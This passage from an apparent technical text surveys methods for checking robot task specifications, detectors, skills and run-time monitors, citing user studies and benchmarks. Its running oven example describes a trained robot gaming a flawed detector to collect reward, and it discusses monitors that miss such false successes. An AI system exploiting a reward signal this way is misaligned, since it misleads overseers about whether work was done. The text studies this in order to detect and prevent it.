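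In *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to improve these results by making people work through examples. Their 55 participants played a similar game in which they answered either "valid" or "invalid". Two groups had to draw paths before answering. Participants in these groups drew three winning paths that met the specification if they thought it was valid, or one losing path if they thought it was invalid. For one of these groups, a program rejected any path that broke the specification.

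The control group, which drew no paths, scored 62%. The groups that drew paths scored 66% without feedback and 67% with it, and the differences were not statistically significant. Drawing paths roughly doubled the time people took. If participants either knew the answer or guessed at random, the overall average of 65% means they knew it in about 30% of cases. The same calculation gives 18% for the earlier study.

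The drawing task may have failed because a bad specification usually allows good behaviour too. Someone who finds three winning paths may stop looking for a losing one. One participant took a more promising approach by imagining that the robot was "trying to get tagged".

Both studies used an abstract game and mostly untrained people, so an owner who knows the kitchen might do better. Still, human review of a formula is not clearly more reliable than the language-model critic that judged 13 of 24 planning files correctly. People may answer easier questions more reliably, such as whether they would accept a particular plan.

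### Showing plans that satisfy the goal

For the goal "nothing is on the table", 42 of the robot's 48 shortest plans put something in the bin, so an owner shown one of the 48 at random has a 7 in 8 chance of seeing the problem without reading any logic.

Checking a random sample of plans works much less well when bad plans are rare. If one plan in 100 is unacceptable, ten random plans have only about a 10% chance of including one. Grouping plans that end in the same state helps. The 48 kitchen plans have only eight endings, so the owner can check them all. Ten objects would give 3.7 billion plans but 1,024 endings. However, grouping by ending can hide harm that occurs along the way.

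Hurley and colleagues suggest automatically showing people edge cases, such as behaviours that only just satisfy the formula. This could reveal a badly chosen limit. For example, if a rule lets the robot move a glass by up to 5 mm, the owner would see a run in which the glass moves 4.9 mm. It would not reliably reveal a missing condition. If the robot empties a table by putting everything in the bin, it fully satisfies a formula that only requires the table to be empty, so the run may not be shown as an edge case.

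*Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes a tool called STL Debugger. The user writes a formula, looks at example behaviours, and revises the formula if the behaviours differ from what was intended. The researchers used the tool to correct their own formulas for dangerous traffic situations and found it useful even for people with a background in logic.

Any such display can show only what the model represents. If the model has no predicate for broken things, the display cannot show that the mug would break, and the owner would have to notice in the list of actions that it is tossed.

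### Finding a plan that separates two goals

A more efficient approach is to write several versions of the goal and look for plans that satisfy some but not others. Suppose the owner says, "Clear the table, and don't throw away anything I need." A language model produces four possible goals:

- **Empty table:** nothing is on the table.
- **Passport kept:** nothing is on the table, and the passport is not in the bin.
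- **Nothing binned:** nothing is on the table, and nothing is in the bin.
- **Crockery only:** the mug and the plate are in the cupboard.

The robot can leave each of the three objects on the table, put it away or bin it, so there are 3³ = 27 possible final states. Eight satisfy "empty table", four satisfy "passport kept", one satisfies "nothing binned" and three satisfy "crockery only".

An ordinary planner can find plans that separate two goals, G₁ and G₂. It searches for a plan whose final state satisfies G₁ but not G₂, then for the reverse. To separate "empty table" from "nothing binned", it would search for a plan that leaves the table empty and at least one object in the bin. If no plan exists in either direction, the two goals are interchangeable for this robot and starting state.

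The owner wants everything put away and judges five plans. The middle columns show which goals each plan satisfies.

| Final state | Empty table | Passport kept | Nothing binned | Crockery only | Owner's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passport in the bin, the rest put away | Yes | No | No | Yes | Reject |
| Mug in the bin, the rest put away | Yes | Yes | No | No | Reject |
| Passport on the table, the rest put away | No | No | No | Yes | Reject |
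| Plate in the bin, the rest put away | Yes | Yes | No | No | Reject |
| Everything put away | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Accept |

If the owner never made mistakes, rejecting the first two plans would rule out every goal except "nothing binned". Prasad, Austen and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*, designed their tool, PICK, to allow for user mistakes. Each rejected plan counts as a vote against every candidate goal that the plan satisfies, and PICK removes a candidate after two votes. Under this rule, PICK removes "empty table" after the second plan, "crockery only" after the third and "passport kept" after the fourth.

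A candidate also needs a vote in its favour, and "nothing binned" gets one when the owner accepts the last plan. This stops PICK from choosing a goal just because it is the only one left. If the language model had never suggested "nothing binned", the same four rejections would have removed every candidate, and the owner would have known that none was right.

The method can also correct an owner's false belief that the robot can only put things away, because some of the plans show objects in the bin. But it cannot expose an error that all the candidate goals share unless the error happens to appear in a plan. If none of the four goals mentions breakage, the method will not choose a separating plan to test for it.

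Reward machines that accept different sequences of events can be compared in the same way. In the mug example, the faulty machine that allows washing and storing in either order accepts the sequence {stored}, {washed}, in which the robot puts the dirty mug in the cupboard, then takes it out and washes it. The correct machine rejects that sequence. This comparison would not detect the fault in the machine that gives 0.2 for every wash, because that machine accepts the same sequences as the correct one. Finding that fault would require comparing the policies that earn the most reward.

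### How much does it help?

Prasad and colleagues tested PICK on regular expressions (patterns for matching text) and on policies for who may access what. In each study, 50 people chose directly from a list of candidates, 50 classified examples with the list visible, and 50 classified examples without it. The table shows how often people found the correct candidate or, for dates, recognized that no candidate was correct.

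| Problem | Chose from a list | Classified examples, list visible | Classified examples, list hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strings of a's and b's | 22% | 60% | 72% |
| Times of day | 62% | 66% | 84% |
| Dates, with no correct candidate | 26% | 70% | 66% |
| Variable names | 50% | 58% | 58% |
| Access to financial and legal documents | 40% | 66% | 70% |
| Access to a gradebook | 46% | 68% | 66% |
| Access to servers and firewalls | 46% | 60% | 64% |

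Classifying examples helped most with the a's and b's and with the dates. The differences for variable names and servers were not statistically significant. In the access-policy study, people who classified examples were also two to four times as likely to reject every candidate, although one was always correct. A user who ends up with no policy is inconvenienced but at least knows about it. People who chose from the list were more likely to end up with a subtly wrong policy.

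In a test of PICK on temporal logic, 50 people with no assumed knowledge of the logic classified sequences of lights for three problems and reached the correct formula 56% of the time. In earlier studies, people trained in the logic had written correct formulas for the same problems 43% and 44% of the time. The comparison is biased in PICK's favour, because the novices' candidates always included a correct formula, while the trained participants had to write their own. The incorrect candidates were realistic, since the trained participants had written them.

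Even with PICK, 44% of the novices' attempts failed. The participants also worked from someone else's description, which had a definite right answer. Owners may find plans easier to judge when the passport is their own, or may discover they haven't decided what they want. None of these studies used planning goals or reward machines.

### Translating the formula back into English

Back-translation, which Bayat and colleagues built into their system, is easier to set up because it needs only fixed rules. It can expose a wrong object or a missing condition. For example, an owner who reads "The mug and the plate are in the cupboard" should notice that the goal doesn't mention the passport.

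Translating a formula back into English is less useful for finding errors in the logic. Greenman and colleagues note that people can turn `Red U Green` into "Red is on until Green is on" without showing that they understand it. A program can produce the same literal translation, which leaves the owner to guess whether the green light must ever come on. A more helpful translation would spell out a consequence, such as "The robot may not leave the mug unwashed forever."

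Siu and colleagues provide the most direct evidence. They showed participants some specifications as formulas, some as decision trees and some as indented English text. Participants liked the English best, but the format did not significantly affect their accuracy.

If a language model writes the back-translation, it should not see the original request. Otherwise, it may repeat what the owner asked for instead of describing the formula.

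The nl2spec system links each part of a formula to the words it came from. In one example, it pairs "do not hold at the same time" with `!(g0 & g1)`. The user can correct one pair without rewriting the whole formula, and the system then translates the sentence again. These links make it easier to find a mistranslated phrase, but they don't help find a requirement that the owner forgot to mention, because no phrase corresponds to it.

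Cosler and colleagues measured how much better sub-translations help, using Codex in place of a human user. Bloom, a weaker language model, had failed on 11 sentences that Codex translated correctly. After receiving Codex's sub-translations, Bloom got four of them right. In another test, adding four of the 36 benchmark sentences to the prompt as worked examples raised Codex's score from 16 to 21. Codex had not previously solved three of those four, so they could account for three of the five extra successes.

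*ClarifySTL* (2026) describes a newer system that looks for vague or ambiguous wording in a request and asks about it before finishing the formula. If an owner said, "Put the mug away soon after washing it," such a system should ask how soon, because signal temporal logic needs a number. The paper reports that the system interacts efficiently and produces formulas that match what users meant.

### Idle clauses and impossible plans

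A vacuity check looks for parts of a formula that have no effect. A program replaces one part with something much stronger or weaker and tests whether the result changes.

Replacing `F stored` with "false" in the earlier rule `G (washed → F stored)` gives a formula that forbids washing. If every plan the robot proposes also satisfies this stricter formula, the original rule holds only vacuously. The check doesn't show whether that is a mistake, since a rule about a stop button should also go unused on most days.

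The same check works on a formula alone, without any plans. Greenman and colleagues found that people often wrote `G(Red) U (not Red)`, probably when they meant that the red light stays on for a while and then goes off. The paper calls this formula unsatisfiable, but under the usual definition of U it is true whenever the red light is off at the start. If the light starts on, the formula is false, because `G(Red)` requires the light to stay on forever while U requires it to go off eventually. Replacing `G(Red)` with "false" therefore doesn't change when the formula is true, which shows that `G(Red)` has no effect.

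The equivalent check for a planning file is whether any goal condition is already true in the starting state. This would catch a file that wrongly lists the passport as starting in the drawer, but not a goal with a missing condition.

Action descriptions need their own tests, but someone can write these from ordinary knowledge of kitchens. The next table has one test for each of the four mistakes in the earlier file that describes the actions `open-up`, `carry`, `toss` and `wash`. The cupboard and the drawer start shut, and no action in the file can close them once they are open.

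| Test | Result with the correct file | Mistake it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Find a plan that ends with the mug inside a shut cupboard | No plan exists | `carry` does not require an open door |
| Open the drawer and carry the passport there | The plan is valid | `carry` requires clean objects |
| Open the cupboard and carry the passport to the drawer | The plan is invalid | Opening one door opens them all |
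| Open the cupboard, toss the mug in and check its condition | The mug is broken | `toss` does not break anything |

The first test uses the planner, which is good at finding loopholes, to check the file. The last test works only if someone thinks about breakage.

### Altering the specification on purpose

Mutation testing checks whether a set of tests can catch mistakes in a specification. A program makes small changes to the specification, such as deleting a condition or swapping two objects, and runs the tests on each altered version. If an altered version gives the same test results as the original, the tests would have missed that mistake in the original.

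Suppose the goal has three conditions: the mug is in the cupboard, the plate is in the cupboard, and the passport is in the drawer. The owner has supplied two tests. A state with everything put away should satisfy the goal, and a state with everything in the bin should not. Both tests still pass after a program deletes any one condition. The owner can fix this by adding three states that should fail, each with a different object in the bin and the other two put away. Each new test detects one of the deletions.

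The four tests in the table give the same results if the program deletes `(on-table ?x)` from the preconditions of `carry`, so they also miss this error. In the altered file, the robot can carry the mug to the drawer and then to the cupboard. Because `carry` never removes an object from its previous place, the planner would then list the mug in both places. A fifth test could check that the robot cannot carry something that is no longer on the table.

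Sometimes an altered specification is equivalent to the original, so no test can distinguish them. This happens, for example, when `G(Red)` is replaced with "false" in the formula about the red light. An undetected change can therefore indicate a condition that has no effect rather than a missing test.

When a language model has written only one goal, altered versions of it can also serve as candidates for separating plans. For the access policies, Prasad and colleagues modified the correct policy to allow more requests, fewer requests or a partly different set. Deleting the passport condition from the kitchen goal would lead to a plan that leaves the passport on the table or throws it away, which the owner could reject. But if the goal never mentioned the passport, there would be no condition to delete, and the program would have to add conditions about objects that the file lists but the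 goal omits. It could add one about the passport only if the file listed it.

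## Testing detectors and skills, and tracing a failure to its source

A correct formula does not help if the robot's camera cannot recognize a stored mug or its gripper cannot hold one. People have to test detectors and skills in the real world, or in a good simulator, and check the results against something more reliable than the robot's own log.

### Measuring a detector in the states the robot visits

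A detector audit should report separate error rates for each symbol and each kind of mistake. If a detector reports ten symbols, always gets nine of them right, and wrongly reports `stored` on 20% of steps, its overall accuracy is still 98%. Accuracy is also misleading for rare symbols. If the mug is in the cupboard in only 3% of the test images, a detector that never reports `stored` is right 97% of the time.

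The choice of test images matters just as much. In the earlier oven example, the detector wrongly reports `stored` half the time from one spot, where the mug's reflection is visible, and is right everywhere else. A robot that moves at random spends 2% of its steps there. The trained robot washes the mug in three steps, then waits at the spot until the false label appears, which takes two steps on average. Suppose also that the mug is in the cupboard in 10% of the images from the randomly moving robot, none of them taken from the spot.

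| | Random movement | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Steps spent at the spot | 2% | 40% |
| Steps with a false `stored` | 1% | 20% |
| `stored` reports that are false | 9% | 100% |

An audit of the trained policy could go like this:

1. Record the robot's runs with something the detector does not use, such as a second camera or a person who opens the cupboard.
2. Check every step on which the detector reported a symbol that pays out reward or ends a skill. This gives the share of reports that are false.
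3. Check a random sample of the other steps, to find events that the detector missed.
4. Repeat the audit after any retraining, because the new policy may go to different places.

A tester can measure how much damage the detector's errors do by comparing policies trained with its labels to policies trained with true labels, as RM-VLM did for a robot arm.

Skills that forecast their own effects need a similar test, because a forecast can be accurate on recorded demonstrations but wrong about what the robot is about to do. Quartey therefore ran the movements each PACTS skill generated and compared the skill's forecast with the true predicate values from the simulator. The forecasts were much closer to those values than guesses based on how often each predicate is true.

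### How many trials does a skill need?

A test of a skill should sample starting states from the skill's whole claimed precondition, including awkward ones, such as a mug with its handle facing away or a drawer that is only just open far enough. Some trials should start from the states that earlier skills leave behind, since the robot will encounter those most often. A few should start just outside the precondition, to check whether the precondition is too narrow.

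After each trial, the tester measures the effects independently. For example, the tester can use a scale under the cupboard shelf to confirm that a mug has arrived, without relying on the robot's camera.

If a skill fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

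p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Trials without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A single failure in 300 trials raises the limit from 1.0% to about 1.6%.

The trials have to be independent. If a tester uses 30 mugs ten times each, and success depends only on the mug, there are only 30 independent trials and the limit is 9.5%. The measurement also has to detect the failures. If it misses half of them, the limit for 300 clean trials doubles from 1% to 2%. A scale cannot detect a chip in a mug, so no number of trials with the scale would put a limit on the rate of chipped mugs.

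The limit is also an average over the starting states in the test. Suppose putting the passport away fails whenever the drawer's gap is under 22 cm and works otherwise, and only 0.1% of the test states have such a gap. The skill has a 74% chance of completing 300 trials without a failure. But if the skill for opening the drawer usually leaves a 21 cm gap, the robot will fail on most days.

A plan with many skills needs more trials per skill, because each skill's limit has its own chance of being wrong. To be 95% confident that a 1% limit holds for all ten skills in a plan, a tester needs about 530 clean trials per skill instead of 300.

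### Contracts with a required probability

*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality* (Neary, Samyal and colleagues, 2023) turns such limits into a guarantee for a whole plan. Each skill has a set of entry states, a set of exit states, a time limit and a required probability. A skill meets its contract if, from every entry state, it reaches an exit state within the time limit with at least the required probability. The same next skills must be able to start from all of a skill's exit states.

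For a plan that uses skills with required probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ,

P(the plan reaches its target) ≥ p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

This does not assume that failures are independent, because each probability holds from every state where the skill may start, regardless of how the earlier skills went. An average success rate gives no guarantee for each starting state.

The method starts from the requirement for the whole task and finds the lowest set of skill success probabilities that would meet it. It then trains the skills that fall short, and recalculates if one of them cannot improve enough.

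In the main test, an agent had to cross a labyrinth with at least a 95% chance of success. The shortest route led through rooms containing lava, and each of the agent's movements had a 10% chance of going wrong. The skill for one lava room needed a success rate of 0.97 but reached only 0.88 by the end of its training budget. The system then switched to a longer route without lava. This route used five skills, and each needed a success rate of 0.99, since 0.99⁵ is about 0.951. The system trained only skills used on one or both of these routes.

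Neary and colleagues also rearranged the same rooms into new labyrinths. For the last one, the system already had every skill it needed and could confirm, without taking a step in that labyrinth, that its plan met the 95% requirement.

The guarantee depends on how accurately each skill's success rate is estimated. Neary and colleagues ran each skill 300 times from randomly chosen entry states and used the average success rate, which they describe as a rough estimate of the true lower limit. Suppose each of the five skills succeeded in 297 of its 300 trials. At 95% confidence, any one skill's true success rate could be as low as 97.4%, and five skills at that rate would all succeed only 88% of the time. In the experiments, though, the predictions closely matched the measured success rate of the whole system.

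The method also assumes that something reliably detects when a skill has reached an exit state. The contracts covered lava only because touching it ended the run. Similarly, a contract for carrying a plate would cover broken glasses only if breaking one counted as a failure.

### Testing a robot without seeing inside it

Someone who buys a robot may have no description of its skills to test. *Autonomous Capability Assessment of Sequential Decision-Making Systems in Stochastic Settings* (Verma, Karia and Srivastava, 2023) presents QACE, a method that learns such a description by giving the robot instructions and observing the results. QACE needs the names of the robot's capabilities, a list of predicates and a way to tell whether each predicate is true.

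For each capability, QACE considers whether a predicate must be true beforehand, must be false, or does not matter. It asks the same about the effects. Take `carry` and the predicate `clean`:

1. QACE writes two descriptions of `carry` that differ only in whether the object must be clean.
2. A planner looks for instructions that would turn out differently under the two descriptions. Here, the robot could start with a dirty mug on the table and an open cupboard, and receive the instruction to carry the mug there.
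3. The robot tries this several times, usually in a simulator.
4. If the mug reaches the cupboard, QACE discards the description that requires a clean object.

After QACE has settled every predicate, it estimates the probability of each outcome from the recorded runs. In the paper's example, a café robot told to pick something up succeeds 70% of the time, loses its charge 20% of the time and changes nothing the other 10%.

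QACE learned accurate models of five simulated agents. On the four where it could be compared with an earlier method, GLIB-G, it matched GLIB-G's best accuracy with at most 4% as many samples. But it ran each set of instructions only five times, which gives about a 5% chance of seeing an outcome that occurs once in 100 runs.

Verma and colleagues prove that QACE finds every precondition and effect if it has enough predicates to describe the robot's true behaviour. With a smaller vocabulary, what it learns is still true but may be incomplete. For example, without the predicate `broken`, its description would make `toss` look like a harmless way to put a mug in the cupboard.

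QACE also assumes that the truth value of each predicate is correct. In the café test, those values came from the robot's own planning system. An owner who used the same source would learn only what the robot's detectors report after each action, which may be wrong, so the detectors need a separate audit first.

Other programs look for situations that a learned policy handles badly. In *Debugging a Policy*, Steinmetz, Fišer and colleagues (2022) collect test states with random walks from the starting state. They steer the walks towards states that are unlike those already collected or where the policy performs poorly. The method found bugs in neural policies for planning problems, and steered walks worked better than uninformed ones.

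A policy may fail because the task is impossible from its starting state. To prove that the policy is at fault, a tester has to show that a better result was possible, which can be as hard as solving the planning problem. *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing* avoids this by comparing pairs of states, one of which is known to be easier. Suppose a policy can put away two mugs when both are on the table. If one mug is already in the cupboard and the policy takes longer or never finishes, it has a bug. These tests check a policy against the written goal, so a policy that efficiently throws away a passport would pass if the goal allowed it.

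### Replacing one link at a time

When the passport ends up in the wrong place, audits of every link would take a long time. A quicker way to find the cause is to repeat the task with one link replaced by the truth:

1. Restore the starting conditions of the failed run, and decide how to measure the intended goal independently.
2. Replace one link. A person writes the correct goal, supplies the true facts or corrects the action model. To replace a skill in a simulator, the tester moves the objects directly to where the skill should have left them. With a real robot, a person can do that step by hand.
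3. Run the task several times, because skills and detectors do not behave the same way every time.
4. Put the original link back and replace the next one.

The next table has invented results for four robots that should put the mug and plate in the cupboard and the passport in the drawer. Robot A's written goal omits the passport. Robot B often drops the passport. Robot C's written goal also omits the passport, and its gripper cannot pick the passport up. Robot D's written goal and detector both swap the cupboard and the drawer, so the two errors cancel out. Someone might have edited D's goal until everything went to the right place, without realizing that the detector was wrong.

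Each number is how many of 20 runs achieve the intended goal.

| Replaced with the truth (invented numbers) | Robot A | Robot B | Robot C | Robot D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 8 | 0 | 19 |
| Written goal | 19 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Grounding | 0 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Action model | 0 | 8 | 0 | 19 |
| Skills | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Written goal and skills | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Written goal and grounding | 19 | 9 | 0 | 19 |

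Single replacements identify the faults in A and B. For B, the differences between 7, 8 and 9 are no more than chance. No single replacement helps C, because either fault alone makes the run fail, so a tester might wrongly conclude that both the goal and the skills are fine. D works, but correcting one of its errors makes it fail.

Testing every pair would expose the faults in C and D, but the number of combinations grows quickly. It is often easier to start with the truth everywhere and put back one real link at a time:

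| The only link not replaced (invented numbers) | Robot A | Robot B | Robot C | Robot D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written goal | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Grounding | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Action model | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Skills | 19 | 8 | 0 | 19 |

Four tests now find every fault, but this version can miss errors that appear only when real parts work together. With perfect skills, for example, a robot would never stand by the oven, so the detector's error there wouldn't show up. Testing in both directions therefore makes sense.

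Testing a detector by replacing it is harder if its labels supplied the reward during training. A robot that has learned to wait by the oven will probably keep waiting there when it receives true labels. Its log will now show a failure, but the mug will still not be in the cupboard. To find out whether the detector caused the behaviour, the tester has to retrain the policy with true labels.

People can also trace errors this way when software agents send each other text messages. *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) describes AGDebugger, which lets a user return to an earlier message, edit it and rerun the agents from there. In a 30-minute session, every participant edited at least one message. They rated the rewind feature 4.9 out of 5 on average, but this doesn't measure whether they found the real cause of an error.

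### A benchmark that separates the modules

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) used replacement in *Embodied Agent Interface* to find where language models go wrong in household tasks. They tested 18 models on four jobs: interpreting a goal, dividing it into subgoals, choosing actions and writing action descriptions. For each job, the model received correct versions of everything else.

They also had each model choose actions for goals it had interpreted itself. The table gives GPT-4o's results on 100 simulated tasks. The last row is the difference between the first two.

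| | Correct goal supplied | GPT-4o's own version of the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plan could run | 53 | 55 |
| Plan achieved the correct goal | 47 | 42 |
| Plan could run but missed the correct goal | 6 | 13 |

Testing only whether the plans could run would not have revealed any problem with GPT-4o's goals. Across the 15 models tested this way, the average number of plans that ran but missed the goal rose from 8.3 to 11.3, so the effect was larger for GPT-4o than for the average model. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones would probably score much higher.

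Many of the mistakes came from everyday wording. For the task "serve a meal", every model wrote that the chicken should be on the table, but the correct goal was for it to be on a plate.

To test action descriptions, Li, Zhao and colleagues started with a correct set, replaced one description with a language model's version, and checked whether a planner could still find a plan. Most replacements did little harm, but with the model's version of `plug_in`, the planner solved only 9% of the tasks in two categories. The correct description covers devices that have either a plug or a switch, but models usually left out devices with only a switch.

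Another error had hidden this one. GPT-4o's version of `switch_on` did not require the device to be plugged in, so the planner could skip `plug_in`. The planner found a plan that worked when GPT-4o wrote both descriptions, but found none when the researchers combined GPT-4o's `plug_in` with the correct `switch_on`. Correcting one of two errors made a working system fail, as it had with robot D.

The test counts any plan as a success, so GPT-4o's `switch_on` could pass even though its missing precondition might lead a robot to switch on an unplugged lamp.

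### Monitors that watch the robot at work

A run-time monitor looks for signs of failure while the robot is still working, so that the robot can stop or ask for help. *Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026) gives a general definition. The monitor turns everything observed up to time t, written τₜ, into a score s(τₜ) that measures how unusual the run looks compared with successful ones. It raises an alarm at the first moment when the score exceeds a threshold δ:

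T = the earliest t at which s(τₜ) > δ

The false positive rate is the share of successful runs in which the alarm goes off. The mean detection time is the average of T over the failed runs in which the monitor raised an alarm. A monitor that catches one failure in ten after two seconds therefore has a better detection time than one that catches nine in ten after 20 seconds. Anyone comparing monitors also needs to know how many failures each one misses.

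*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* combines two monitors that check for different signs of failure. One, called STAC, compares the movements that a policy plans from one moment to the next, since erratic changes can mean that the policy is uncertain. The other uses a vision-language model to judge whether a video shows the robot making progress. This can catch a robot that moves smoothly and consistently but does the wrong thing.

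In *ReAP*, Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) try to warn of failures before the robot acts. They train a visual detector on successful and failed runs, then train a second model to predict how a proposed action would change the detector's input. They report a good balance between accuracy and early warning with several policies, in simulation and on real robots.

### When the monitor and the robot share a detector

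A monitor adds little protection if it relies on the same detector as the robot. In the oven example, the robot's log shows `washed` followed by `stored`, just as it would after a proper run, so a monitor that reads those labels will not flag anything.

The chance that both miss a failure is

P(both miss) = P(detector misses) × P(monitor misses | detector misses)

Suppose the robot fails 1,000 times and its detector reports success in 100 of those runs. A separate monitor misses 100 of the 1,000 failures, so it catches 90% overall. The table uses invented numbers to show how much the monitor's protection can vary.

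| Relationship between the two | False successes the monitor also misses, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Their errors are unrelated | 10 |
| They use different models but the same camera | 60 |
| They use the same detector | 100 |

The monitor's overall score is the same in every row. To tell these cases apart, a tester has to collect known false successes and count how many the monitor catches.

The monitor can also pick up the detector's errors from its training data. Methods like ReAP learn from runs labelled as successes or failures. If the robot's own detector supplied those labels, the monitor would learn to classify standing by the oven as success.

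Quartey warns that several components can agree because they share a mistake. If a robot confuses two objects, the error can affect its task description, movements and updated map of the room, so that all three agree. Multiplying their confidence scores as if their errors were independent is therefore unjustified.

A scale in the cupboard would catch the mug's false success, because a reflection has no weight. But if the written goal is wrong, a better sensor can only confirm that the robot has achieved that wrong goal.
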